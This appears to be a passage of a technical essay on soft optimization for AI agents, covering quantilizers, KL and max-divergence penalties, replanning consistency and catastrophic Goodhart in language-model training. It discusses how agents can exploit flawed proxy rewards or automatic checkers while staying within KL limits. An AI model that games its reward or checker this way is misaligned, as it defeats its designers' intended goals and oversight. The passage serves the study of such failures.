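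Kosoy computes an exact solution with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. The unknowns are the guaranteed value $v$ and the frequencies $\phi(s,a)\ge0$ with which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $T(s\mid s',a)$ the probability of moving there from $s'$, the program maximizes $v$ subject to

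$$\sum_a\phi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a}T(s\mid s',a)\,\phi(s',a),$$

$$v\;\le\;\sum_{s',a}R(s')\,\phi(s',a)-\frac{\eta}{d_b(s)}\sum_a\phi(s,a).$$

The first line is the balance equation, which holds for every state. The second has one inequality for each state that the adversary might penalize. States that the base policy never visits get a frequency of zero. The agent's probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $\phi(s,a)$ divided by the total frequency of $s$. In a state the agent never visits, it may take any action.

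The linear program for the machine has only ten unknowns: nine frequencies and the value. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so quantilal control is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the running time grows with the number of states, which becomes a problem once the state has to record the past.

### Where the agent starts

An ordinary maximizer would run the machine fast every day from any starting state, but the quantilal agent's best policy depends on where it starts. If the first day is normal, the best policy is to run fast on 18% of later days instead of 20%, and if the first day is fast, it is to run fast forever.

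This happens because the operator's frequencies also depend on the start. A fast first day raises the operator's frequency for fast from 0.09 to 0.19. A hidden penalty that costs the operator 5 euros on average can then be at most 26 euros per fast day, instead of 56. Running fast all the time now guarantees 73.7 euros, while the best mixture without slow days that keeps the largest ratio as low as possible guarantees only 64.7.

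The guarantee holds for an agent that solves the problem once and follows the resulting rule. Suppose instead that the agent solves the problem again every morning, treating that day as the first and recomputing the operator's frequencies from there. It begins slow and mixes normal and fast days as before. But the first time it happens to run fast, its new calculation favours staying fast, and so does every later one. Measured from the original starting point, its largest ratio is about 7 instead of 2, and its guaranteed value falls from 51.2 to 44.2 euros.

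The same dependence also appears in constrained Markov decision processes, where an agent maximizes reward subject to limits on expected costs. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that no single policy is best for every starting distribution in these problems. They also show how to use the solution for one starting distribution to find an upper bound on the best value from another. An agent could use this bound to estimate how much it could gain from a new plan before computing the plan. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) includes a two-state example in which the best policy is usually random, unique and dependent on the starting distribution.

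Haviv pointed out the consequence for planning in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through his example. A process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and the agent has no control. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a safer option that pays 10 dollars per step and one that pays 20 but spends 10% of its time in bad states. If the agent plans from the beginning, it has to reject the second option, because the average would be 15%. If it recalculates with the same limit when it reaches the choice, it can take the second option, because the process can no longer enter the uncontrolled region.

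Chong and colleagues restore the original plan by changing the limit along the way. By the time of the choice, the limit has fallen from 12.5% to 5%, because the branch that did not happen used up the rest. But this correction can also loosen a limit too much. In another of their examples, a person who might win a lottery wants to limit the chance of going broke before retirement. If winning is unlikely enough, the best plan is to squander the prize, because doing so barely raises the overall chance of going broke. Whether this correction is sensible depends on whether the limit should cover branches that can no longer occur.

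Giving more weight to the future helps in some cases. With a discount factor of 0.99, today counts for only 1% of the total, and the agent that recomputes every morning no longer gets stuck at the fast speed. Haviv's example would still be a problem, because there the process can't return from one region to another and the starting point matters however long it runs.

### Average ratios in place of the largest

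Kosoy's penalty uses the largest ratio because the designer knows only that hidden cost is non-negative and has a limited average under the base. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a different assumption, that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ over the states and actions the base policy visits. This allows the proxy to err in either direction. The penalty that follows is based on the chi-squared divergence,

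$$\chi^2=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\left(\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_b(s)}-1\right),$$

here written for states alone. It is the average ratio under the agent's own behaviour, minus 1. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward improves by at least $1/r$ times the difference between the proxy's improvement and $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$.

Chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare events than KL divergence. In the earlier examples, the KL divergence was smaller for a disaster made 100 times more likely than for a harmless change to four actions. The chi-squared divergence is larger for the disaster (0.98) than for the harmless change (0.375), as it should be. But chi-squared divergence doesn't cap the ratio for any single state, so a designer who fears one rare state should prefer Kosoy's version.

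*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) also turns the correlation assumption into a game, in which an adversary chooses the worst true reward with the given correlation. The adversary spreads the penalty over all the states and actions the agent visits unusually often, instead of placing it on one. The correlation does not constrain the true reward in states the base policy never visits, so the adversary can again penalize the agent there without limit.

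All of these penalties discourage any new behaviour, including real improvements. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how much this matters in four small grid worlds. For each world, they trained a safe base policy, a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward and a policy that does what the designers intended. They then checked whether any weight on a visit-frequency penalty would rank the intended policy first. With one standard way of adding randomness to the policies, such a weight existed in all ten training runs for one world and in none for the other three. No weight can work if the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour and is no further from the base. They tested KL and chi-squared penalties, but this last point also applies to a penalty on the largest ratio.

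### Harms that depend on the past

Under the machine's 80/20 rule, there is never a slow day after the first. Suppose the operator uses slow days for maintenance, though nobody has written this down, and the machine breaks if it goes ten days without one. The operator goes any given ten days without a slow day only once in 1,024 times, while the software does so every time. The software still visits each state at most twice as often as the operator does, but the guarantee does not cover this harm, because no penalty on today's speed can represent it.

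The remedy is to add the missing information to the state. If the state also records the number of days since the last slow one, up to ten, there are 21 states instead of three. The operator reaches the ten-day states so rarely that the adversary could charge about 14,700 euros for each day spent in them, which gives the agent good reason to schedule slow days. This works well when designers can guess what kind of memory matters. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* uses the same method on a smaller scale, noting that a larger state space can represent rewards that depend on actions as well as states.

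A designer who cannot guess could make the whole history part of the state. The assumption then covers every possible harm, but the agent can reach each state on only one date and by only one route. The discount weights cancel, and the ratio of visit frequencies becomes the density ratio of the history itself:

$$\frac{d_\pi(h)}{d_b(h)}=\frac{p(h)}{b(h)}.$$

Limiting the largest ratio is now the same as limiting the density ratio of whole trajectories. Under a cap of 2, the software could follow its 80/20 rule for only one day. Every history it could have reached by then would already be twice as likely as under the operator, so it would have to imitate the operator exactly from then on. The linear program also becomes impractical, since thirty choices among three speeds produce about 200 trillion histories.

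In some environments, the designer doesn't need to add a record of the agent's history to the state. The file in Taylor's share-trading example stores every trade, so a full description of the state already contains the whole history.

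## Why KL penalties split over time and quantile cutoffs do not

When a cap on density ratios covers the factory software's whole history, the software has to copy the operator exactly after one day. A KL penalty can also cover whole trajectories, but an agent can apply it one step at a time, with the same weight at every step and without keeping a record of past rewards.

### How KL divergence adds up

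Suppose an agent makes one choice, $a_1$, and then another, $a_2$. The probability of the pair is the probability of $a_1$ times the probability of $a_2$ after $a_1$. This holds for the base policy too, so the density ratio of the pair is a product and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p(a_1,a_2)}{b(a_1,a_2)}=\ln\frac{p(a_1)}{b(a_1)}+\ln\frac{p(a_2\mid a_1)}{b(a_2\mid a_1)}.$$

Averaging both sides under the agent's own behaviour gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

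$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{pair})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{first choice})+\sum_{a_1}p(a_1)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{second choice after }a_1).$$

For longer trajectories, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, each averaged over the histories that the agent's own earlier choices lead to. This holds even if the steps are not independent.

Suppose a clerk books a trip by picking the train or the plane with probability 0.5 each, and then one of two hotels with probability 0.5 each. Depending on the hotel, the total saving is 30 or 0 euros with the train and 20 or 10 euros with the plane. Booking software picks the train with probability 0.6, and then picks the hotel with the larger saving with probability 8/9 after the train and 2/3 after the plane.

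The KL divergence of the first choice is 0.020. For the hotel choice, it is 0.344 after the train and 0.057 after the plane, with a weighted average of $0.6\times0.344+0.4\times0.057=0.229$. The two steps add up to 0.249, which matches the KL divergence calculated directly over the four complete trips. *Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2026) builds a formal calculus around this two-branch rule, because the rule turns a limit on each branch into a limit on the whole.

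By the chain rule, a harmful pattern across many steps can show up in the sum of the KL divergences of single steps. In Taylor's share-trading example, the trader that writes a hostile program makes each trade only twice as likely as the base does, so a bound on additive costs allows it. But each trade adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the KL divergence, which comes to about 69,000 for a program of 100,000 bits.

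### One weight for every step

An agent that maximizes expected proxy utility minus $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from the base follows the exponential rule from the first booking example:

$$p^*(a)=\frac{b(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a b(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

To see why this rule is best, solve it for the utility, which gives $u(a)=\lambda\ln\big(Z\,p^*(a)/b(a)\big)$, and substitute it into the objective. For any distribution $p$,

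$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,b)=\lambda\ln Z-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p,p^*).$$

The agent cannot affect $\lambda\ln Z$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions, so the best choice is $p=p^*$, which has value $\lambda\ln Z$. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to train language models, where $a$ is a complete answer and each step adds a token (a word or part of a word).

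The same argument works when $a$ is any complete trajectory. To find out what the agent does at a single step, let $V(h)$ be the value of a history $h$. For a complete trajectory, this is its utility. For an unfinished one, it is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{u/\lambda}$ over all the ways the base might continue. Adding up $p^*$ over these continuations gives $p^*(h)=b(h)\,e^{V(h)/\lambda}/Z$. Dividing the probability of $h$ followed by $a$ by the probability of $h$ then gives

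$$p^*(a\mid h)=b(a\mid h)\,e^{(V(h,a)-V(h))/\lambda},$$

$$V(h)=\lambda\ln\sum_a b(a\mid h)\,e^{V(h,a)/\lambda}.$$

The first line has the same form as the rule for whole trajectories, with the same $\lambda$ but values in place of utilities. The second line is a recursion that the agent can solve by working backward from the end.

The booking software follows this rule with $\lambda=14.4$ euros, which makes $e^{u/\lambda}$ double with every 10 euros saved.

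| Trip | Saving | Clerk's probability | $e^{u/\lambda}$ | Software's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, better hotel | 30 | 0.25 | 8 | 8/15 |
| Train, worse hotel | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/15 |
| Plane, better hotel | 20 | 0.25 | 4 | 4/15 |
| Plane, worse hotel | 10 | 0.25 | 2 | 2/15 |

Working backward, we find that $e^{u/\lambda}$ averages 4.5 after the train and 3 after the plane, so the values are 21.7 and 15.8 euros. The clerk is equally likely to take either, so the software takes the train with probability $4.5/7.5=0.6$. Adding the two train rows of the table gives the same probability. The value at the start is $14.4\ln 3.75\approx19.1$ euros, which is the expected saving of 22.7 minus a penalty of $14.4\times0.249\approx3.6$.

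The clerk would save an average of 15 euros after either the train or the plane. The train has a higher value because the software will also select among the hotels, and savings vary more between hotels after the train. If the software valued the first choice by the clerk's averages, it would rate the train and the plane equally, and the step-by-step rule would no longer match the rule for whole trips.

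With the right values, a KL-penalized agent's distribution over options doesn't depend on how an interface divides the decision. For example, the agent ends up with the same distribution over 64 options whether it chooses once or answers six yes/no questions, unlike an agent with a fixed cutoff.

Cohen and colleagues also use the step rule in reverse. At each step, $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the density ratio equals the change in value. In the booking example, taking the train raises the value from 19.1 to 21.7 euros, and the better hotel raises it to 30. They can therefore use a language model's own token probabilities to work out how the value changes along an answer, without a separate model to estimate it.

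### What the agent has to remember

If the utility of a trajectory is a sum of rewards, its weight is a product:

$$e^{(r_1+r_2)/\lambda}=e^{r_1/\lambda}\,e^{r_2/\lambda}.$$

By the second step, the factor $e^{r_1/\lambda}$ is the same for every remaining option, so it cancels when the agent rescales the probabilities. In Taylor's two games, a KL-penalized agent therefore chooses its second number the same way whatever the first was. Only exponential weights have this property in general.

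The quantilizer over pairs, which keeps those with $x+y\ge1.5$ at a cutoff of 1/8, does not split over time. Once it has chosen $x$, the second number is uniform from $1.5-x$ to 1, the top $x-0.5$ of the base's range. The first number therefore has density $8(x-0.5)$ between 0.5 and 1.

| First number | Its density ratio | Implied cutoff for the second | Density ratio of the second | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
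| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1/10 | 10 | 8 |

The implied cutoff, which is the agent's remaining allowance, equals the original cutoff times the density ratio so far. This is also the probability that the base would reach the threshold from here. After naming 1, the agent can name anything above 0.5, but after naming 0.6 it has to name at least 0.9.

The allowance can vary much more in a longer task. Over 100 games with a single cutoff of 0.01, the total has to reach about 56.7 points. An agent with the typical 28.8 points halfway through has a remaining allowance of about 0.08. If it has only 25, the base's average, its allowance is about 0.0005. Modest early scores therefore make the agent optimize very hard later.

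*Scalable Soft Optimization* suggests storing the sum of past rewards in the state and giving it as reward only at the last step. The recursion above then works for a quantilizer too. A quantilizer over trajectories behaves like a KL-penalized agent whose utility is 0 above the threshold and minus infinity below it, so at each step it multiplies the base probability of an action by the chance that the base would reach the threshold after that action. Kolb proposes replacing the threshold with a smooth curve, which learning algorithms handle better, and sharpening the curve during training.

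### How max divergence adds up

For independent steps, max divergence adds up exactly, and van Erven and Harremoës show that this holds for Rényi divergences of every order. If later choices depend on earlier ones, the exact rule for two steps is

$$D_{\max}(\text{pair})=\max_{a_1}\left[\ln\frac{p(a_1)}{b(a_1)}+D_{\max}(\text{second choice after }a_1)\right].$$

This takes the largest value across branches, whereas the chain rule for KL takes an average. The largest sum can't exceed the sum of the largest terms, so limits on single steps add up to a limit on the total. *Shifted Composition III* (Altschuler and Chewi, 2024) states this bound for Rényi divergences in general: the total is at most the divergence of the first step plus the largest possible divergence of the second.

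But a limit on the total does not imply a useful limit for each step. The quantilizer over pairs has a max divergence of $\ln 8\approx2.08$, and the first number's is $\ln4\approx1.39$. The second number's max divergence has no finite limit, because its implied cutoff approaches zero as the first number approaches 0.5. Altschuler and Chewi's bound is therefore infinite here, even though the true total is 2.08. The KL divergence of the same rule is also 2.08, which splits exactly into 0.89 for the first number and an expected 1.19 for the second.

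The booking tree gives a smaller example. With a cutoff of 0.75, a quantilizer over complete trips drops only the train with the worse hotel and picks each of the other three trips with probability 1/3. When it takes the train, which happens a third of the time, it always picks the better hotel, so the implied cutoff for the hotel choice is 1/2. After the plane, it picks either hotel with equal probability, as the clerk does, so the implied cutoff is 1, which means no selection at all.

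KL counts every departure from the base in proportion to how often the agent makes it, so a fixed penalty per unit of KL is enough to coordinate the steps. Max divergence depends only on the trajectory with the largest ratio, so every other trajectory can rise to the same ratio without increasing the divergence. How much the ratio can still rise at a given step depends on what the agent has already done.

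A similar problem arises in differential privacy, which limits density ratios by bounding how much any one person's data can change the probability of a published result. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) studies analysts who set the limit for each analysis as they go, and uses a "privacy filter" to stop them before they exceed a total fixed in advance. A soft optimizer could similarly choose its cutoffs freely and switch to imitation once their product reaches $q$. This would keep the guarantee but waste some of the allowance. If the agent reserves a ratio of 4 for the first number, only a ratio of 2 remains for the second. The quantilizer over pairs can use a ratio of 10 after naming 0.6, because its density ratio for that first number is below 1.

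### A penalty is different from a budget

A designer might prefer to set a KL budget, a fixed limit on the total KL divergence, instead of a penalty weight. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution for a single decision, which is again the exponential form, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the divergence equals the budget. For complete trips, a budget of 0.249 and a penalty weight of 14.4 euros therefore give the same plan.

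They stop being equivalent if the agent plans again. With the penalty, it can recompute at the hotel stage using the same 14.4 euros and reach the same probabilities as before. With a fresh budget of 0.249, it gets different ones:

| Rule at the hotel stage | Better hotel after the train | Better hotel after the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 89% | 67% |
| Fresh budget of 0.249 | 84% | 84% |
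| Remaining budget of 0.229 | 82% | 82% |

The original plan selects harder after the train because the choice of hotel is worth 30 euros there and only 10 after the plane. The fresh budget is the same in both cases, so it amounts to a penalty of about 18 euros per unit of KL after the train and 6 after the plane. It also allows too much KL in total, since ten steps with a budget of 0.249 each could use ten times the original amount.

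Subtracting the KL used in the first step from the budget doesn't solve the problem either. The remaining 0.229 is an average over branches, and the plan uses 0.344 in one branch and 0.057 in the other. To follow its plan, the agent has to keep the same penalty coefficient or remember the right budget for each branch. A KL budget therefore has the same difficulty as a quantile cutoff, and only the KL penalty splits into identical rules for each step.

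The distinction matters in practice because, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes, developers often adjust the penalty weight during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which makes the penalty act like a budget.

### Luck and choice

So far, the agent has controlled everything that happens. Now suppose the office can buy an ordinary ticket that saves 60 euros, or a standby ticket that saves 100 euros with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The clerk buys each type half the time. The standby ticket saves 50 euros on average, so it is the worse choice.

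If software quantilizes trajectories with a cutoff of 0.25, it keeps only those in which the standby ticket works, which make up exactly a quarter of the clerk's trajectories. It then always buys standby, as if it could control whether the ticket works, and saves 50 euros on average instead of 60.

Other cutoffs make it too cautious. At 0.75, it keeps every trajectory that saves at least 60 euros, so it buys standby a third of the time. It would still buy standby only a third of the time if a successful standby ticket saved 200 euros, although standby would then be a much better choice. Kolb notes that conditioning on high returns can be risk-seeking or risk-avoiding, depending on the situation.

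Conditioning on luck can also break the safety guarantee. Suppose chance draws the first number in Taylor's two games and the agent chooses only the second, still aiming for a total of 1.5. After a 0.6, the agent has to name a number in the top tenth. Chance draws 0.6 as often as the base does, so these pairs are 10 times as likely as under the base, above the cap of 8. After a 0.51, they are 100 times as likely. When the agent named both numbers, it kept this ratio at 8 by choosing low first numbers less often than the base does.

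Exponential weights on trajectories have a similar problem, but always in the risk-seeking direction. With $\lambda=20$ euros, the standby ticket gets a value of

$$20\ln\!\left(\tfrac12e^{100/20}+\tfrac12e^{0}\right)\approx86\text{ euros,}$$

and the software buys it 79% of the time. The exponential grows so fast that good luck counts for much more than bad luck.

The remedy is to penalize only the agent's own choices. When the agent and the base face the same environment, the probabilities of chance events are the same for both and cancel in the density ratio. The KL divergence of a trajectory therefore already counts only the choices. The mistake is to reweight trajectories as if the agent could also change the odds. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, give the correct recursion, written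 here with the notation of the factory example:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\lambda\ln\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that reward plus the value of what follows. The agent takes a plain average over chance outcomes, and takes the logarithm of an average exponential only over its own possible actions. The standby ticket is now worth 50 euros, and the software buys it 38% of the time, which is rightly less than the clerk's 50%.

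Quantilizers can avoid the problem if they rank complete plans by expected utility, as in the original theory. Kolb considers it infeasible to break this down into a distribution over actions at each step.

Ranking plans would also change the behaviour of a KL-penalized agent. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two cities a colleague visits, and a plan names a hotel for each. The KL divergence between distributions over plans counts both hotel choices in full, but each choice contributes only half of its saving to expected utility. The agent would therefore weight each hotel by $e^{u/(2\lambda)}$, and would barely favour cheaper hotels in a city the colleague is unlikely to visit. The same $\lambda$ applies at every step only if the penalty is on trajectories and the odds of chance events stay fixed.

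### The price of adding up

The averaging that lets KL divergence add up also makes it a weak limit on rare events. Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million under the base. The most likely that an agent can make it under a KL limit of $K$ is the probability $p$ that solves

$$p\ln\frac{p}{b}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-b}=K,\qquad b=10^{-6}.$$

Under a max divergence limit of $K$, it is simply $b\,e^K$. Both limits are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

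| Limit | Highest probability under a KL limit | Highest probability under a max divergence limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 0.012 | 0.0000011 |
| 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.0000027 |
| 5 nats | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.022 |

A limit of 5 nats on KL divergence allows the disaster to happen 41% of the time, about 2,800 times as often as the same limit on max divergence. Over a 1,000-token answer, 5 nats averages only 0.005 per token. The agent could cause the disaster with certainty at a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, because the divergence needed to make an event certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity.

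KL limits are still useful if the base is safe enough and the limit is small. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyses language models trained on automatically checked answers, points out that a KL limit controls the probability of exploiting the checker only relative to the original model's probability of doing so. It guarantees a small absolute probability only when both the original probability and the limit are small.

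Rényi divergences of order below 1 are even weaker. *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence* (2026) describes a process that usually copies a series of fair coin tosses but sometimes produces all heads. If it does each half the time, each toss is heads 75% of the time. The KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the divergence of order 0.5 never exceeds 0.69. An agent could write a program of any length half the time and stay within that limit.

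### When the proxy has a heavy tail

The weakness matters most when a rare event has an enormous proxy utility. Kwa and colleagues study this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score highly on a reward model that predicts people's ratings. Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the trained model close to the original. The reward is the true utility plus an error, and its distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential.

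Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves any average reward you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The construction is simple. To add roughly $c$ to the average reward, move a probability of $c/t$ onto rewards above some high level $t$. If the original probability of such rewards is $F(t)$, the KL divergence is about

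$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c}{t\,F(t)}.$$

Suppose $c=10$ and the tail is the power law $F(t)=t^{-3}$. At $t=1{,}000$ the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, and at $t=1{,}000{,}000$ it is about 0.0003. With the exponential tail $F(t)=e^{-t}$, the divergence stays near 10 nats at both levels, because the rarity of extreme rewards, measured in nats, grows in proportion to their size.

The chain rule extends this result to language models that write one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues reweight complete answers by reward and then derive the token probabilities that produce them. The expected KL divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence for complete answers, so they also become arbitrarily small. If the true utility has a light tail, its average has to stay close to the original model's, even as the reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic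 Goodhart.

A limit on max divergence rules out the unlimited rise in reward. For the power law above, with rewards starting at 1, the original average reward is 1.5. A quantilizer with a cutoff of 0.01 raises it to 7.0, and no policy with the same cap on density ratios can raise it further.

But a quantilizer can fail to improve true utility. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that samples from the base on condition that the reward exceeds a threshold. A quantilizer does the same, and lowering its cutoff raises the threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects only for error, and expected true utility falls back to the base's average. If the error's tail is light enough and true utility has no upper limit, expected true utility instead grows without limit.

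The theorem about KL shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. One model's rewards were approximately normal across 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. They suspect that when training on such models goes wrong, the error depends on the true utility, which their more favourable theorems assume does not happen.

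A bounded reward would also prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it can introduce a new error. The paper's example is a stock-trading agent, whose real gains and losses have heavy tails. If its designers clip the reward, all losses beyond the limit count the same, so the agent has no incentive to keep an extreme loss from growing.

Zhang and colleagues look for a remedy in divergences between KL and max divergence. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in reward for a family of heavy tails that includes $e^{-\sqrt t}$. In their training runs with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Rényi penalties also avoided the late decline in quality seen with KL penalties.

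That result does not cover power laws, for which a divergence limits the gain only if its order is high enough. The construction above works for any order below 1.5 with a tail of $t^{-3}$, and for any order below 11 with a tail of $t^{-1.1}$. Only max divergence limits the gain for every reward distribution with a finite average.

For an order $\alpha$ above 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy multiplies the base probability of an answer with reward $r$ by

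$$\max(r-\tau,\,0)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

and rescales, where $\tau$ is a threshold that depends on the limit. (If the limit is loose enough, the policy just picks the answers with the highest reward.) As $\alpha$ rises, the exponent approaches zero, every answer above the threshold gets the same weight, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. As $\alpha$ falls towards 1, the weights become exponential.

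For every order above 1, the agent therefore has to remember the rewards it has already earned. At order 2, a trajectory with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ has weight $r_1+r_2-\tau$ if this is positive and zero otherwise. If the threshold $\tau$ is 10, an agent that has already earned 8 gives a next reward of 4 twice the weight of a next reward of 3. An agent that has earned 6.5 gives a next reward of 3 no weight.

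## Whether soft optimizers keep to their own plans

A quantilizer over whole trajectories has to remember what it has already done, because the cutoff its plan implies for the remaining steps depends on those actions. An agent without that memory has to plan again from its current situation. In Taylor's two-game example, a joint plan with a cutoff of 1/8 lets the agent name any second number above 0.5 once it has named 1. If the agent recalculates after the first game with the same cutoff, it considers only numbers above 0.875. It no longer wants to follow its original plan, even though its goal is the same and nothing unexpected has happened.

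Philosophers and economists call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses the term for any series of choices that serves an agent badly even though each choice seems well suited to the agent's concerns. One example is a person who always plans to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence at each chance to save.

### Three kinds of planner

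The modern literature starts with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), which deals with people whose preferences between two dates change as the dates come closer. Such people can bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan among those they will actually follow. Without further assumptions, only people who discount the future exponentially have no need to do either.

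Later writers distinguish three kinds of planner. A naive planner makes the best plan at each step, ignoring that it will plan again. A sophisticated planner predicts its later choices and takes them as given. A resolute planner, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990, makes a plan once and sticks to it. People are rarely sophisticated planners. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute.

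All three kinds of quantilizer can play the two games. The cutoff is 1/8, and the table allows for two kinds of foresight.

| Planner | First number | Second number | Average total | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | from the joint plan | from the joint plan | 1.667 | 8 |
| Naive | from the joint plan | top eighth | 1.771 | 32 |
| Sophisticated, with a fresh cutoff for each game | top eighth | top eighth | 1.875 | 64 |
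| Sophisticated, with a total ratio of at most 8 | same as the base | top eighth | 1.438 | 8 |

The naive agent's first number averages 0.833, as in the joint plan, and its second averages 0.9375. A first number of 1 is four times as likely under the joint plan as under the base. The fresh cutoff then multiplies this by 8, which gives the ratio of 32.

The naive agent scores higher than the resolute one only because it moves further from the base. With a ratio of 32, a single cutoff on the pair would average 1.833 and equal separate cutoffs would average 1.823. The naive agent does worse than both because it applies its selection in the wrong places. It usually selects harder in the second game than it had planned to, but about one time in sixteen, when its first number is below 0.625, it selects less hard.

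The last row applies Strotz's advice to a quantilizer. This agent aims to limit the total ratio to 8 but predicts that it will use the full factor of 8 in the second game. The only plan within the limit that it will actually follow is to imitate the base in the first game. It scores 0.23 points less than the resolute agent because it can foresee its later choice but has no way to commit to a different one.

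Naive planning becomes more dangerous over longer tasks. Over 100 games with a cutoff of 0.01, the resolute agent gains about 7.7 points over the base. A naive agent, which makes a new plan with the same cutoff before each game, gains about 13.7 because it treats the remaining games as the whole task each time. But its guarantee weakens far more than its score improves. Every game multiplies the largest density ratio by at least 1.5, and the first 94 games raise it above $10^{25}$. The factor per game grows as each plan concentrates its selection on fewer remaining games, so the last six games multiply the ratio by a further factor of more than a million.

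For an agent with a fixed KL penalty, these distinctions don't matter, because recalculating with the same weight always returns the original plan.

### The value of being a quantilizer

To compare plans made at different times, we need the value that an agent places on its prospects. For a quantilizer, this is its expected proxy utility, which is the average of the top fraction $q$ of what the base would produce. If $Q(t)$ is the level of proxy utility that the base stays at or below with probability $t$, this top-$q$ average is

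$$A_q(u)=\frac1q\int_{1-q}^{1}Q(t)\,dt=\max\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]\;:\;\frac{p}{b}\le\frac1q\right\}.$$

The second expression restates Taylor's result that no other rule with the same cap on density ratios does better.

Financial mathematicians have studied the same quantity for decades under the names average value at risk, tail value at risk and expected shortfall, and use it to decide how much capital a bank should hold against its losses. *Dynamic risk measures* (Acciaio and Penner, 2009) defines it with the same cap, as the worst expected loss over all probability distributions whose density ratio to a reference distribution is at most $1/q$. Swapping gains and losses turns results about this risk measure into results about quantilizers, and vice versa, because a regulator looks at the worst outcomes and a quantilizer at the best.

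The KL-penalized agent also has a counterpart in finance, where its value, $\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_b[e^{u/\lambda}]$, is known as the entropic risk measure, again with gains in place of losses. One of the main questions in the field is whether risk measures give compatible answers at different dates. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Pitera, 2016) links the strongest form of compatibility to Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis for solving a problem backward from its last step.

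### Two standards of consistency

Roorda and Schumacher (2005), in *Time Consistency Conditions for Acceptability Measures*, distinguish several standards that an agent's values might meet. The strongest, dynamic consistency, requires that if the agent will value option A at least as highly as option B tomorrow, whatever happens in between, it already does so today. For the values they study, this is equivalent to requiring that today's value stay the same when everything that follows an event is replaced with the sure amount it will then be worth. This replacement makes calculation easy.

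Sequential consistency is weaker. It rules out only cases where the agent judges a prospect valuable today although it is sure to judge it worthless tomorrow, or the reverse. Today's value must lie between the lowest and highest values the agent might assign tomorrow.

The top-$q$ average fails even this weaker test. Roorda and Schumacher show this with an example by Philippe Artzner and colleagues. With the signs changed, the example becomes a booking problem. A clerk picks one of two travel agencies uniformly at random, then picks one of its three fares the same way. The first agency's fares save 10, −12 and −14 euros against the standard fare, where a negative number is an extra cost. The second agency's save 20, −22 and −22 euros. Booking software has a cutoff of 2/3.

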